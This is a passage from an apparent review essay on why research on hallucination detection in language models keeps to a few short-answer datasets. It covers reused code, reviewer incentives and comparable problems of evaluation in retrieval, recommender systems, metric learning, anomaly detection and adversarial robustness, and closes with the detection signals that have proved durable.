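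Computing cost explains the choice of small models less well than it seems to. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* ran models with 70 or 72 billion parameters in four to eight hours per pairing on a B200, a newer GPU with 180 gigabytes of memory. Twelve pairings would take 48 to 96 hours, less than many papers already spend on 8-billion-parameter models. Access to hardware may matter more than cost. A group that owns one A100 can run a small model whenever it likes. A 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter needs 140 gigabytes of memory, so the group would have to rent a bigger machine, combine several GPUs or compress the model.

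### How code and set-ups pass from paper to paper

Researchers also save time by reusing one another's code. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) document this unusually well. They introduce a probe called LapEigvals, which uses attention maps, the tables of how strongly each token draws on itself and the tokens before it. For each token, they average the attention it receives from itself and from later tokens, then subtract the attention it gives itself. They keep the largest of these values from every attention map, compress them to 512 numbers and train a standard classifier on those.

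Binkowski and colleagues took most of the rest of their setup from earlier work. They prepared TriviaQA, CoQA and SQuAD with the public code for EigenScore, which is partly based on the code for semantic entropy. They modified a prompt from *Semantic Entropy Probes* to get answers from the models, and adapted the judge's prompt from another paper on probes. They needed one GPU to collect the attention maps and ordinary processors for nearly everything else. Chen and colleagues, who developed EigenScore, had also taken their choice of questions and their labelling rules from earlier papers.

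The dataset sizes in the two papers show how closely the set-ups are related.

| Number of questions | Dataset in Chen and colleagues | Dataset in Binkowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 3,610 | Natural Questions | NQ-Open |
| 5,928 | SQuAD | CoQA |
| 7,983 | CoQA | TriviaQA |
| 9,960 | TriviaQA | SQuAD |

The four numbers are the same, but three of them are listed for a different dataset. Binkowski and colleagues also call SQuAD by the name of a TriviaQA subset. This is probably an error only in the description, because the shared code would have loaded the right questions either way.

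Researchers who know the weaknesses of the standard test still have reasons to use it. Five of the six people who wrote *The Illusion of Progress*, which criticizes ROUGE-L labelling, also wrote the LapEigvals paper. The LapEigvals paper uses an LLM judge for labelling, which avoids that flaw, but it keeps the usual datasets and adds HaluEval and TruthfulQA.

A second chain runs from ICR Probe to TriLens, a detector that measures how uncertain a model's internal predictions are at each layer. Yang and colleagues test TriLens with the same three models and on the same four datasets as ICR Probe (HaluEval, SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA). They compare it with the same five baselines plus ICR Probe, and their classifier has hidden layers of the same sizes. They report an average AUROC gain of 0.121 over ICR Probe.

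With Gemma-2-9B as the answering model, ICR Probe has the same AUROC to four decimal places in both papers on all four datasets. With the other two models, its scores differ by 0.005 to 0.007. Yang and colleagues say they ran every baseline themselves on randomly sampled questions and averaged the scores over five random seeds. A fresh run would be very unlikely to reproduce four scores exactly, so these four may come from the earlier paper. The gain on those datasets is 0.08 to 0.11, too large for small differences between runs to explain, but readers can't be sure that both detectors were tested on the same questions.

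When researchers reuse an earlier paper's code, they also inherit the flaws in its tests. Successive papers have copied a set-up that uses HaluEval's ready-made answers, whose wording can reveal which ones are false. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes an older case, a German credit dataset from 1994 whose documentation mixed up or wrongly described the categories of eight variables. A statistician published a corrected version in 2019, but the original is still widely used.

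Shared toolkits reduce the work further. LM-Polygraph is a free software package that runs many uncertainty methods through one interface. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) list 29 ready-made methods, from perplexity to several versions of semantic entropy, and say that their work "lowers the barrier to entry". Someone with a new formula doesn't have to write the baselines. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) also releases the data needed to estimate semantic entropy, so that people without a GPU can work on better estimators.

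Toolkits don't have to narrow the field. Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark has eleven tasks, which also include translation, summarisation and checking individual claims in four languages, so a researcher who uses it can test on translation almost as easily as on trivia. But data that supports only semantic entropy mostly makes it easier to produce another version of that method.

### What reviewers reward

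The standard test is inexpensive to run, and peer review is a common explanation for why researchers stop there. A reviewer who sees TriviaQA, a Llama model and five known baselines can compare the new method with the others in the results table. With a new dataset, the reviewer also has to ask whether the reference answers are correct, whether the questions are ambiguous and whether the wording gives away the labels. TriviaQA has some of these problems too, but researchers rarely have to defend using it.

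In three papers, the stated reasons for choosing datasets are precedent and convenience. Chen and colleagues chose "four widely used question answering datasets". Yang and colleagues describe theirs as common in earlier work on detectors that read activations. Binkowski and colleagues picked datasets "previously utilised in the context of hallucination detection", and ran their additional experiments on TriviaQA alone because it has "a reasonable input size and number of examples". In these passages, none of the researchers argue that trivia questions resemble the situations in which people need a detector.

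Complaints that reviewers accept such reasons are older than language models. In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) wrote that reviewers did not ask why researchers had chosen their datasets or what kinds of errors their methods made. She also argued that reviewers interpreted "machine learning contribution" narrowly, as a new algorithm or theoretical analysis. Longjohn and colleagues, citing earlier papers, report that machine-learning researchers still undervalue work on data. Both accounts come from people in the field, and neither tests whether reviewers respond differently to otherwise similar papers that use old or new datasets.

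ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, so anyone could count how often reviewers of detection papers ask for another baseline, another of the usual datasets or a different kind of test. The count would also show whether reviewers are the obstacle to using different tests. Reviewers may well ask for more datasets often, which might explain why recent papers list more of them but still keep to short factual questions.

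Some evidence suggests that reviewers aren't generally biased against new datasets. NeurIPS, another of the largest conferences, has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021. In 2024 that track accepted about 25% of submissions, compared with about 26% for the main track. These similar rates don't prove equal treatment, because people who submit datasets may put in more work than the average author, but they make it hard to argue that good datasets can't get published.

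Reviewers have little time for unfamiliar material. NeurIPS received 9,467 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. About 20,500 people reviewed the 2025 papers. At four reviews per paper, each person wrote an average of about four reviews within a few weeks. ICLR received roughly 11,600 submissions for its 2025 conference. For 2026, Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for recognising AI-written text, counted 19,490 submissions and 75,800 reviews, or 3.9 reviews per paper, according to a report in *Nature* in November 2025.

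These decisions are also inconsistent. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on 26% of them. When they repeated the experiment with 882 papers in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23%. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5% (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). Reviewers therefore agree more often than chance would predict, mainly because they reject many of the same papers. But the organisers estimated that about half of the papers accepted in 2021 would have been rejected if they had run the process again.

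Inconsistent review decisions reward groups that submit many papers. Suppose each submission has an independent one-in-four chance of acceptance. A group that submits three papers has a 58% chance of at least one acceptance, and a group that submits ten has a 94% chance. These figures exaggerate the benefit of extra submissions because quality also affects decisions. But even if every reviewer tries to be fair, a noisy process favours projects that finish quickly, because a group can submit more of them.

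### Dataset concentration across AI

AI researchers often rely heavily on a few datasets. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) analysed 3,765 benchmarks from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all the other language datasets together, and the same was true of the top 5% in computer vision.

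Part of this gap comes from age, since researchers have had more years to use older datasets. Ott and colleagues therefore did a separate comparison of datasets with first results in 2018. Among these, the top 22% of language datasets and the top 21% of vision datasets were used as much as the rest combined. Use was still uneven, but much less so than across datasets of all ages.

Their figures also show the risk of making a new benchmark. Of the 1,318 language benchmarks with at least one result, only 661, about half, had results from three or more different dates. Papers with Code missed some results, so the true share of benchmarks with little follow-up may be smaller, but someone who spends a year on a dataset faces a real chance that few others will use it.

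Ott and colleagues summarise a 2021 study by Koch and colleagues, which found that a few prominent organisations had created a large share of the most popular datasets and that this concentration was increasing. Language research was an exception, with more new, task-specific datasets than other areas. Hallucination detection differs from the rest of language research in this respect, possibly because it reuses datasets made for other tasks, a practice the study found was growing. TriviaQA, Natural Questions, CoQA and SQuAD all began as tests of question answering, and detection researchers adopted them once language models could answer most of the questions.

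Researchers also had this habit before deep learning became dominant in the field. Wagstaff examined 152 papers from the 2011 edition of ICML, another leading conference. Of the 148 with experiments, 55 used data from the UCI archive, a standard collection of mostly small datasets, and 34 used only UCI data, artificial data or both. Only one of the 148 interpreted its results in terms of the subject the data came from. Wagstaff noted that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms, with no visible effect on botany or mycology.

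### How cheap methods can spread without bad intentions

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, models how such habits could spread without cheating or deliberate strategy. It simulates 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Laboratories earn credit for positive results. From time to time an old laboratory closes, and a successful one founds a new laboratory that copies its methods with small random changes.

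Each laboratory has a power *W*, the chance that it detects a true effect, and an effort *e* between 1 and 100. More effort lowers the rate of false positives α but slows the laboratory down:

$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1 - W)e}, \qquad h = 1 - 0.2\log_{10} e$$

Here *h* is the chance that the laboratory starts a new study in a given round. The simulations begin with *W* = 0.8 and *e* = 75. The table compares a laboratory with these starting values to one that makes the minimum effort.

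| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| New studies per round | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Positive results per round | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Share of positive results that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes nearly nine times as many positive results as the careful one, so more new laboratories copy it, and effort falls throughout the population. Smaldino and McElreath also let laboratories repeat one another's studies and penalised those whose results failed to replicate. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

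In hallucination detection, a false positive would be a gain that comes from luck or faulty labels. Effort would mean using larger test sets and several labelling rules, and carefully rerunning the baselines. The field does resemble the simulation, but the simulation only shows that selection could produce the pattern. Nobody has measured whether detection groups that put in less effort publish more or train more students. Every positive result in the simulation also earns full credit, whereas a real paper with a weak comparison may attract few citations or fail in review.

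### An illustrative choice between a score and a dataset

This example uses invented numbers to show how the incentives could work for a researcher on a three-year contract. A new detection score takes three months, because the code, data and baselines already exist. A new dataset takes nine months, mostly for writing questions and checking labels. Half of each kind of project eventually gets published. A published paper on a new score gets 20 citations. One published dataset in ten becomes a standard test and gets 600 citations, while the others get 15 each.

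| | Only new scores | Only new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Projects in three years | 12 | 4 |
| Expected publications | 6 | 2 |
| Expected citations | 120 | 147 |
| Chance of creating no standard test | – | 81% |
| Expected citations in that case | – | 28 |

Datasets earn more citations than scores on average. But four times out of five, a researcher who makes datasets ends up with about two papers and 28 citations, compared with six papers and 120 citations for a researcher who makes scores. Someone who needs a new job in three years has good reason to choose scores. A large laboratory can take the risk more easily, because if it supports twenty dataset projects at once, it has a 64% chance of creating at least one standard test.

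The result depends mainly on datasets taking longer to make. If a dataset also took three months, the researcher could make twelve, expect 441 citations, and have a 46% chance of creating a standard test. The example leaves out the benefit to everyone else, which can be large because a good dataset helps hundreds of later papers, while its creator receives only citations.

### Other explanations

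Besides incentives, the gains may be small because the problem is hard. A model's uncertainty contains limited information about whether its answer is true, and after several years of work, new formulas may have little left to extract. This fits the fact that many uncertainty methods get similar scores. It doesn't explain why researchers keep returning to the same questions, since a hard problem would produce small gains on varied data too.

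Short answers are cheaper to check, and LLM judges are more reliable on them than on longer ones. This helps to explain why so few papers test on long legal or medical documents, but it doesn't explain why researchers favor trivia. They can also check mathematics by comparing the final number and code by running it, and Li and colleagues include both in their benchmark. Checking long answers can be affordable too. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* used 31 GPU hours to judge long encyclopedia-style answers from two models.

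The best argument for standard tests is that a young field needs them. Longjohn and colleagues point out that shared datasets let researchers compare methods directly and run a first check before moving on to expensive or risky applications. Vashurin and colleagues described research on uncertainty in language models as "quite fragmented", with many results that nobody could compare. Such a field could reasonably settle on a few datasets for a while.

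Detection researchers use the same datasets but run their tests differently, so readers still can't compare scores across papers. Wagstaff made the same observation about the UCI archive. Direct comparison was supposed to justify using the archive, but differences in data splits, settings and metrics prevented it. The need for a common test can explain why the field began with a few datasets, but it is a weaker defence of how researchers use them now.

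These explanations may all be partly right, but the evidence for them differs. Papers document the computing costs, the shared code and the stated reasons for choosing datasets. Conference organisers have measured the number of submissions and the inconsistency of reviews. Only testimony and plausible reasoning support the claims that reviewers prefer familiar tests in detection papers and that researchers choose projects in response. The newer papers with seven or twelve datasets show that these incentives don't keep every researcher on trivia questions.

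### Has AI made these papers cheaper?

AI tools have probably made papers in general easier to write. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) compared researchers' output before and after their abstracts began to show signs of AI-written text. On arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computer science, their output rose by about a third relative to similar researchers. Some of them may have adopted AI because they were already planning to write more, so the tools may not have caused the whole increase.

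Evidence from the conferences is less direct. Pangram classified about 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated, but only about 1% of the papers. In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues checked 300 submissions and reported more than 50 fabricated citations, each missed by three to five reviewers. Pangram and GPTZero both sell detection software and benefit from alarming results. Their findings suggest that some authors and reviewers hand work to AI without checking the result, but they don't show how much time anyone saved or whether papers on hallucination detection differ from the rest.

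Detection experiments suit AI coding agents because the code is public, a run takes hours, and the result is a single number to raise. An agent can also test dozens of formulas overnight, which makes it easier to find one that wins by luck. In the example above, suppose agents cut the time for a new score from three months to one, while a dataset still takes nine months because people have to check the labels. The researcher could then finish nine scores, instead of three, in the time one dataset takes. If AI also wrote the questions and labelled the answers, datasets would be faster to make too, but their labels would contain the same kinds of errors that LLM judges already make.

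## Have other fields gone through the same thing?

Researchers in at least five other fields have retested years of published gains and found that many were small or absent. The causes and responses varied by field.

### Document retrieval: gains over weak baselines

The oldest of these cases is document retrieval, ranking documents by their relevance to a query. Researchers test their systems on shared collections from TREC, a series of evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST. Each collection has documents, queries and human judgements of which documents are relevant. The usual score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and rises as relevant documents move up the ranking.

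*Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) tabulated the scores that papers at two leading conferences reported on the TREC collections. Dozens of experiments claimed improvements, often statistically significant ones, but there was little evidence that retrieval had improved over the decade. *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a workshop paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, reports that the same survey covered 108 papers from 1998 to 2008. On one collection, the free search engine Terrier beat all but four of the results published since Terrier's release in 2005. Few papers on any collection beat the best system from the original TREC evaluation, even though the TREC entrants had worked without seeing the relevance judgements.

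The individual gains could all be real and still not add up. Suppose a basic search engine misses documents that use synonyms of the query's words. One paper adds a thesaurus, and another adds words taken from the top-ranked documents. Each beats the basic engine, but both fix the same weakness, so using both may be hardly better than using one. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) tested this by applying newer techniques to 101 existing systems. The techniques often improved the weak systems significantly but almost never improved the strong ones, which they commonly made worse.

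Kharazmi and colleagues also found that readers had drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from the 2009 survey. Its graphs compared many papers that used short queries with TREC entries that used much longer descriptions of what the searcher wanted. When Kharazmi's team compared only short-query results, some papers beat the best TREC score on each collection the team re-examined, and most papers did on two of them.

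The survey became famous, but researchers went on using weak baselines. *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (Lin, 2018) compared the neural retrieval models in two new papers with query expansion, an older method, tuned on the same data. Query expansion scored 0.297, the same as the first paper's best model, and 0.299 against 0.272 for the second's. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) then reviewed 109 papers that had used one TREC collection between 2005 and 2018. In 60% of them, even the best result was below query expansion with its default settings. The highest score in any of the papers was from 2009. When Yang, Lu and colleagues added five neural models to a well-tuned baseline, only one gave a significant gain, from 0.303 to 0.315.

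Lin took back the criticism a year later in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021). Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, had begun to produce gains that held up against strong baselines. Retrieval started to improve again because a better kind of model arrived, and there is little sign that stricter testing was responsible. This case also seems to weaken the premise that years of small gains show a field has reached its limit.

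### Recommender systems: many datasets, same problem

Recommender systems suggest films, books or products based on users' past choices. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) looked at 18 conference papers that proposed neural methods for doing this. They could reproduce only seven. They then reran those seven experiments, adding carefully tuned versions of simple older methods, such as recommending what similar users liked. Six of the seven neural methods often lost to at least one simple method. On a dataset of product reviews, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five for 54% of users, compared with 42% for the neural method.

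The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10% to 20%, but its lead over a tuned linear model was at most 5% and disappeared on one of the measures. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) extended the work to 26 papers. They found much the same result, as simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12 neural methods they could reproduce.

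Hallucination detection papers rely on the same few datasets, but these 18 papers used more than 20 public datasets, most of which appeared in only one or two papers. The false gains came mainly from untuned baselines and from comparing each neural method mostly with other neural methods. Using more datasets would not by itself protect hallucination detection from the same errors, and it could make results even harder to compare.

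The field responded in 2020, when its main conference, RecSys, opened a track for reproducibility papers. The track grew from 2 papers that year to 22 in 2025. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) reviewed all 51 papers and concluded that the track had improved transparency and documentation. However, the papers still relied on a narrow set of datasets, algorithms and ways of testing.

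In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025), Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach examined 13 papers on recommender systems that try to infer what a user wants to do. They got the code from five papers to run, or 38%, almost exactly the share in the 2019 study. Each of the five models still lost to at least one traditional method. For one model, the supplied test data overlapped with the training data for 17,290 of 23,566 users. *A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems* (2024) found links to code in only 21 of the 75 papers in this subfield that included experiments. Two of the three researchers behind the 2025 study also worked on the 2019 one, so it isn't independent confirmation, and five models is a small sample. But the team used fixed rules to choose the papers, all from highly ranked conferences and journals, and released its own code.

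### Metric learning: tuning on the test set

In metric learning, researchers train a network to place similar images close together, so that a user can search for pictures like a given one. Most papers propose a new loss function, the formula that training minimises. Many claimed more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss from 2006.

In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim trained 14 methods with the same network, the same image processing and equally careful tuning, and repeated each run ten times. The table shows how often the image closest to a query belonged to the same class as the query.

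| Dataset | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best of the 13 other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB200) | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars (Cars196) | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products (SOP) | 73.1% | 76.2% |

Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend over time as roughly flat. That fits the results on the bird photographs, where the 2006 method came first. On the other two datasets, the best newer method leads by 3 to 4 percentage points, well beyond the variation between runs. So there was some progress, though far less than the papers had claimed.

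They identified several causes. Most papers had no separate validation data. Researchers checked accuracy on the test set throughout training and reported the highest value, so random fluctuations inflated the results. Some also switched to a better network. One widely cited paper used ResNet50, while the methods it was compared with had used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 already scored 48.7% on the bird dataset, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet. Many papers also copied low baseline scores that seem to come from a flawed 2016 implementation, instead of running the baselines again.

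Musgrave and colleagues published their code and a corrected test procedure, which some later researchers used alongside the old one. *Deep Relational Metric Learning* (2021), *Potential Field Based Deep Metric Learning* (2024) and *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) all keep the usual settings for their main comparison and report the corrected test separately. Even researchers who accept the criticism have a reason to keep the old settings, which let them compare a new score with years of published ones. These three papers can't show how common the corrected test has become, and their evaluations are probably more careful than average, since all three respond to the critique. In *Potential Field Based Deep Metric Learning*, the new method still beats the previous best under the corrected test, by 1.9 points on cars and 1.1 on birds, so a proposed method can be better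 even when the field's usual test is poor.

### Anomaly detection: flawed datasets and scores

The closest parallel to hallucination detection is anomaly detection in time series, where a detector has to find unusual events in data such as a machine's temperature readings. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) examined the most popular datasets and found four problems. Many anomalies were trivial to find. Some series had far more anomalies than a real system would. Some labels were wrong or arbitrary. In some datasets, anomalies tended to come near the end of the series, so a detector that always flagged the last point had a good chance of being right.

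Wu and Keogh measured how easy the tasks were by trying to solve each series with one line of code, such as one that flags any jump above a threshold. This worked for 316 of the 367 series in the Yahoo collection, or 86%. They searched for settings that fitted each series with the answers in view, so 86% isn't a fair score for a detector. Still, the result shows that success on most of these series is little evidence of a complicated neural network's value.

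The labelling errors could also make a better detector score lower than a worse one. One dataset of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, such as Independence Day and a large protest. A detector that found all seven and nothing else would have scored zero.

A common scoring rule, point adjustment, made the problem worse by giving a detector credit for a whole anomalous stretch if it flags any point within it. Under this rule, a detector that flags 5% of all points at random has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of getting full credit for an anomaly that lasts 100 points. ROUGE-L labels have had a similar effect in hallucination detection, where using them makes answer length competitive with elaborate detectors.

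Wu and Keogh asked hundreds of research groups for better data and received none, so they built their own archive. The field has adopted it slowly and only in part. Four years later, in *Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?*, Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) still complained of the "persistent use of flawed evaluation metrics". They also found that the leading neural detectors had in effect learned linear functions that much simpler methods can match.

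Some recent papers have changed their tests. *PaAno* (2026) drops point adjustment and uses TSB-AD, a newer benchmark that *EngineAD* (2026) describes as over 1,000 curated series. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) recomputes the scores of older neural detectors without point adjustment instead of copying them. But *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) still lists several of the criticised datasets as commonly used, and reports that TSB-AD includes some Yahoo and Numenta series. It removes those series before testing, which leaves 314 from TSB-AD and Wu and Keogh's archive combined.

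### Adversarial examples: tests that were too weak

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered in ways that a person would hardly notice but that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers have proposed many defences, and they test each by attacking it. A weak attack fails, which makes the defence look strong. An attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence, called an adaptive attack, often succeeds.

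*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that researchers have used adaptive attacks to defeat more than 50 published defences. This took a lot of work, and in one study the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, responded with a checklist of common mistakes, which they planned to keep updating. They warned that a useless defence could satisfy every item and that some of the strongest known defences did not. The checklist didn't end the problem. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, bypassed thirteen more defences, although the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks. They chose the thirteen as teaching examples, so the result doesn't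 measure the field's failure rate. In 2022, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* still reported that stronger attacks later broke most published defences.

That paper also proposed a way to check whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defence. Researchers modify the classifier so that adversarial examples are certain to exist, then run the attack. If it finds none, it is too weak, and its failure against the real defence is little evidence that the defence works.

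Public leaderboards helped more directly, because they ran every defence in one framework and excluded kinds of defence that are hard to evaluate. But *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) describes a decade of slow progress on simple versions of the problem, and argues that language models make the problem harder to define and measure. Better tests revealed the lack of progress but didn't fix it, because the problem itself is difficult.

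### Where shared benchmarks worked

The history of image recognition is strong evidence that a field doesn't always go wrong when many people compete on the same test, despite what these five cases could suggest. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, was the field's main test for years. The best system in its annual competition left the right category out of its top five guesses for about 26% of images in 2011 and for less than 4% in 2015.

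In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of competition on the same images had produced tricks that worked only on those images. They built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models largely held, and a gain of one point on the old images went with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new ones. They concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, and that repeated use of the old test set had not caused the drop.

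The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who suggested that paper's title, concludes that the useful product of a benchmark is its rankings, because they carry over to new conditions far better than scores do. The statistician David Donoho credits much of the progress in speech recognition and machine translation to what he calls the common task framework. In this framework, competitors with the same goal train on a public dataset, and a referee scores their entries on test data they can't see.

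Document retrieval had all three parts during the TREC evaluations. Later papers reused TREC's data without the referee, and their results were often worse than those of the original entries. TREC's organisers recorded the best score on each collection, but according to Kharazmi and colleagues, few researchers or reviewers paid enough attention to these scores. Speech recognition researchers charted their field's scores and saw steady progress for years. In music retrieval, similar charts showed that scores on some tasks had stopped improving, and researchers moved on to new tasks.

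### Which conditions does hallucination detection meet?

The ImageNet result counters one objection to hallucination detection research, that years of work on TriviaQA must have fitted the detectors to its questions. It can't address objections about weak baselines or biased labels, because researchers tested every ImageNet model on the same images with the same labels. The table compares the two fields on the conditions that seem to have mattered.

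| Condition | ImageNet | Hallucination detection on short-answer datasets |
|---|---|---|
| All methods face the same items and labels | Yes | Only within one paper or benchmark |
| A score from one paper is comparable with a score from another | Mostly | No |
| A referee scores entries on hidden data | Yes, in the annual competition | Not in the usual papers |
| Gains are large compared with chance | Yes | Often not |
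| Rankings hold when the test is repeated | Largely | Often not |

The first difference, which explains several of the others, is that hallucination detectors classify answers that don't exist until a model writes them, whereas an ImageNet photograph has its label before any model sees it. Two teams can use the same TriviaQA questions and still run different tests, because their models may write different answers.

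Test size also matters. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so the standard error of a model's accuracy is about 0.2 percentage points, much smaller than the improvements of those years. In tests of hallucination detectors, the standard error is often as large as the reported gain.

Nobody seems to have repeated the ImageNet experiment for hallucination detectors by writing new trivia questions in the same way as the old ones. An easier test is to check whether two teams get the same ranking on the old questions. Two teams had four detectors in common that they ran on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, and the rank correlation between their results was −0.2, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Four detectors are too few for a reliable estimate, but the rankings differed even with the same dataset and model, whereas the ImageNet rankings stayed similar on new images.

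The OpenHalDet benchmark meets the first condition within its own results, though its leading detector changes from task to task. That isn't necessarily a fault in the benchmark, because a detector can work well on trivia and poorly on code.

Outsiders can check results more easily in hallucination detection than in several of the five fields, for the same reasons that new detectors are easy to test. Critics began publishing large retests within about two years of semantic entropy's first appearance in 2023, whereas a decade of retrieval papers had come out before the survey added up their gains.

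## What has the field learned that lasts?

A finding lasts if groups with no authors in common reproduce it on different models and datasets, and if later work builds on it. A record score on TriviaQA rarely passes this test because it depends so much on the set-up. Some of the ideas behind the scores pass it more often.

The table shows five detectors from the OpenHalDet benchmark, by Li and colleagues, with their average AUROCs over eight question-answering datasets.

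| Detector | Signal | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | Agreement among samples | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Semantic entropy | Agreement among samples | 0.660 | 0.625 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.712 | 0.760 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Self-evaluation | The model's verdict on its own answer | 0.685 | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
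| SAPLMA | Activations, with labelled training | 0.760 | 0.810 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

### Three signals that several groups have found

An answer is more likely to be correct when a model's other samples agree with it. Manakul and colleagues found this for biographies and Kuhn and colleagues for short answers, and others have since confirmed it on newer models. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, drew 16 answers to each of 1,500 short factual questions from a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. They measured confidence in an answer as the share of samples that agreed with it, which gave an AUROC of 0.825. Asking the model about its own answer gave 0.559 or 0.596, depending on the method. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* builds on the earlier work by estimating semantic entropy with 41% fewer samples on average for the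 same performance.

Agreement is informative in many settings, but not all. The main contrary evidence comes from Hussain and Kantarcioglu, who found that SelfCheckGPT averaged only 0.557 on HaluBench across twelve models.

Models can also partly judge their own answers. Kadavath and colleagues showed this in 2022 with Anthropic's models and found that self-judgement improves with model size. The self-evaluation row in the table extends the first result to four open models from two other developers. *Why Don't You Know?* tested stated confidence on questions with one correct answer, using the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how much a model's accuracy improves when it refuses the questions with the highest uncertainty. Random refusals score 0 and a perfect ordering scores 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.855, while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B scored 0.427 and 0.437. Self-judgement isn't reliable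 in every model, however. Matta and colleagues reported low scores for a model that was nearly certain about almost everything, so its stated confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

The third signal is in the activations. Since Azaria and Mitchell's work in 2023, several teams have trained small classifiers to extract it. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests on HaluBench, the SAPLMA probe scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on the twelve models. The signal was stronger in the later layers, with an AUROC of 0.741 at 20% of the network's depth and 0.898 at 85%. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) extends probes from whole answers to individual names and other entities in long texts.

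Probes work when their users have labelled answers similar to the ones they want to check, but many lose most of their accuracy on other data. The evidence supports the claim that probes can extract a signal with the help of labelled examples, but not that they can detect truth in general.

### How an old probe compares with newer ones

SAPLMA, a probe from 2023, still does about as well as later methods, which suggests that probe design has not improved much since then. On HaluBench, it ties with Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own DRIFT. On TruthfulQA, it scores higher than DRIFT with eleven of the twelve models, averaging 0.706 against 0.669. In OpenHalDet, with Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA averages 0.784 over all tasks and the later PRISM averages 0.783.

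The two teams ran different versions of SAPLMA. Azaria and Mitchell used a network with three hidden layers. Li and colleagues' version has two, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's is a logistic regression on the last token's activations, with no hidden layers. All three work, so the details of the classifier seem to matter little. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results also suggest this. When they replaced DRIFT's main innovation, the differences between layers, with the layers' joined activations, the average on HaluBench rose slightly, from 0.879 to 0.883.

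Newer designs have made more progress on unfamiliar data. PRISM, ICR Probe and SpikeScore all beat SAPLMA in Deng and colleagues' transfer tests, though no other group has confirmed those results yet.

### Is semantic entropy better than perplexity?

Both methods are common baselines, so their order ought to be clear by now. The table collects five comparisons on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Set-up | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | Lead of semantic entropy |
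|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Progress*, no solved examples | 0.83 | 0.79 | +0.04 |
| The same, five solved examples | 0.85 | 0.83 | +0.02 |
| Deng and colleagues (*CHORD*) | 0.71 | 0.65 | +0.06 |
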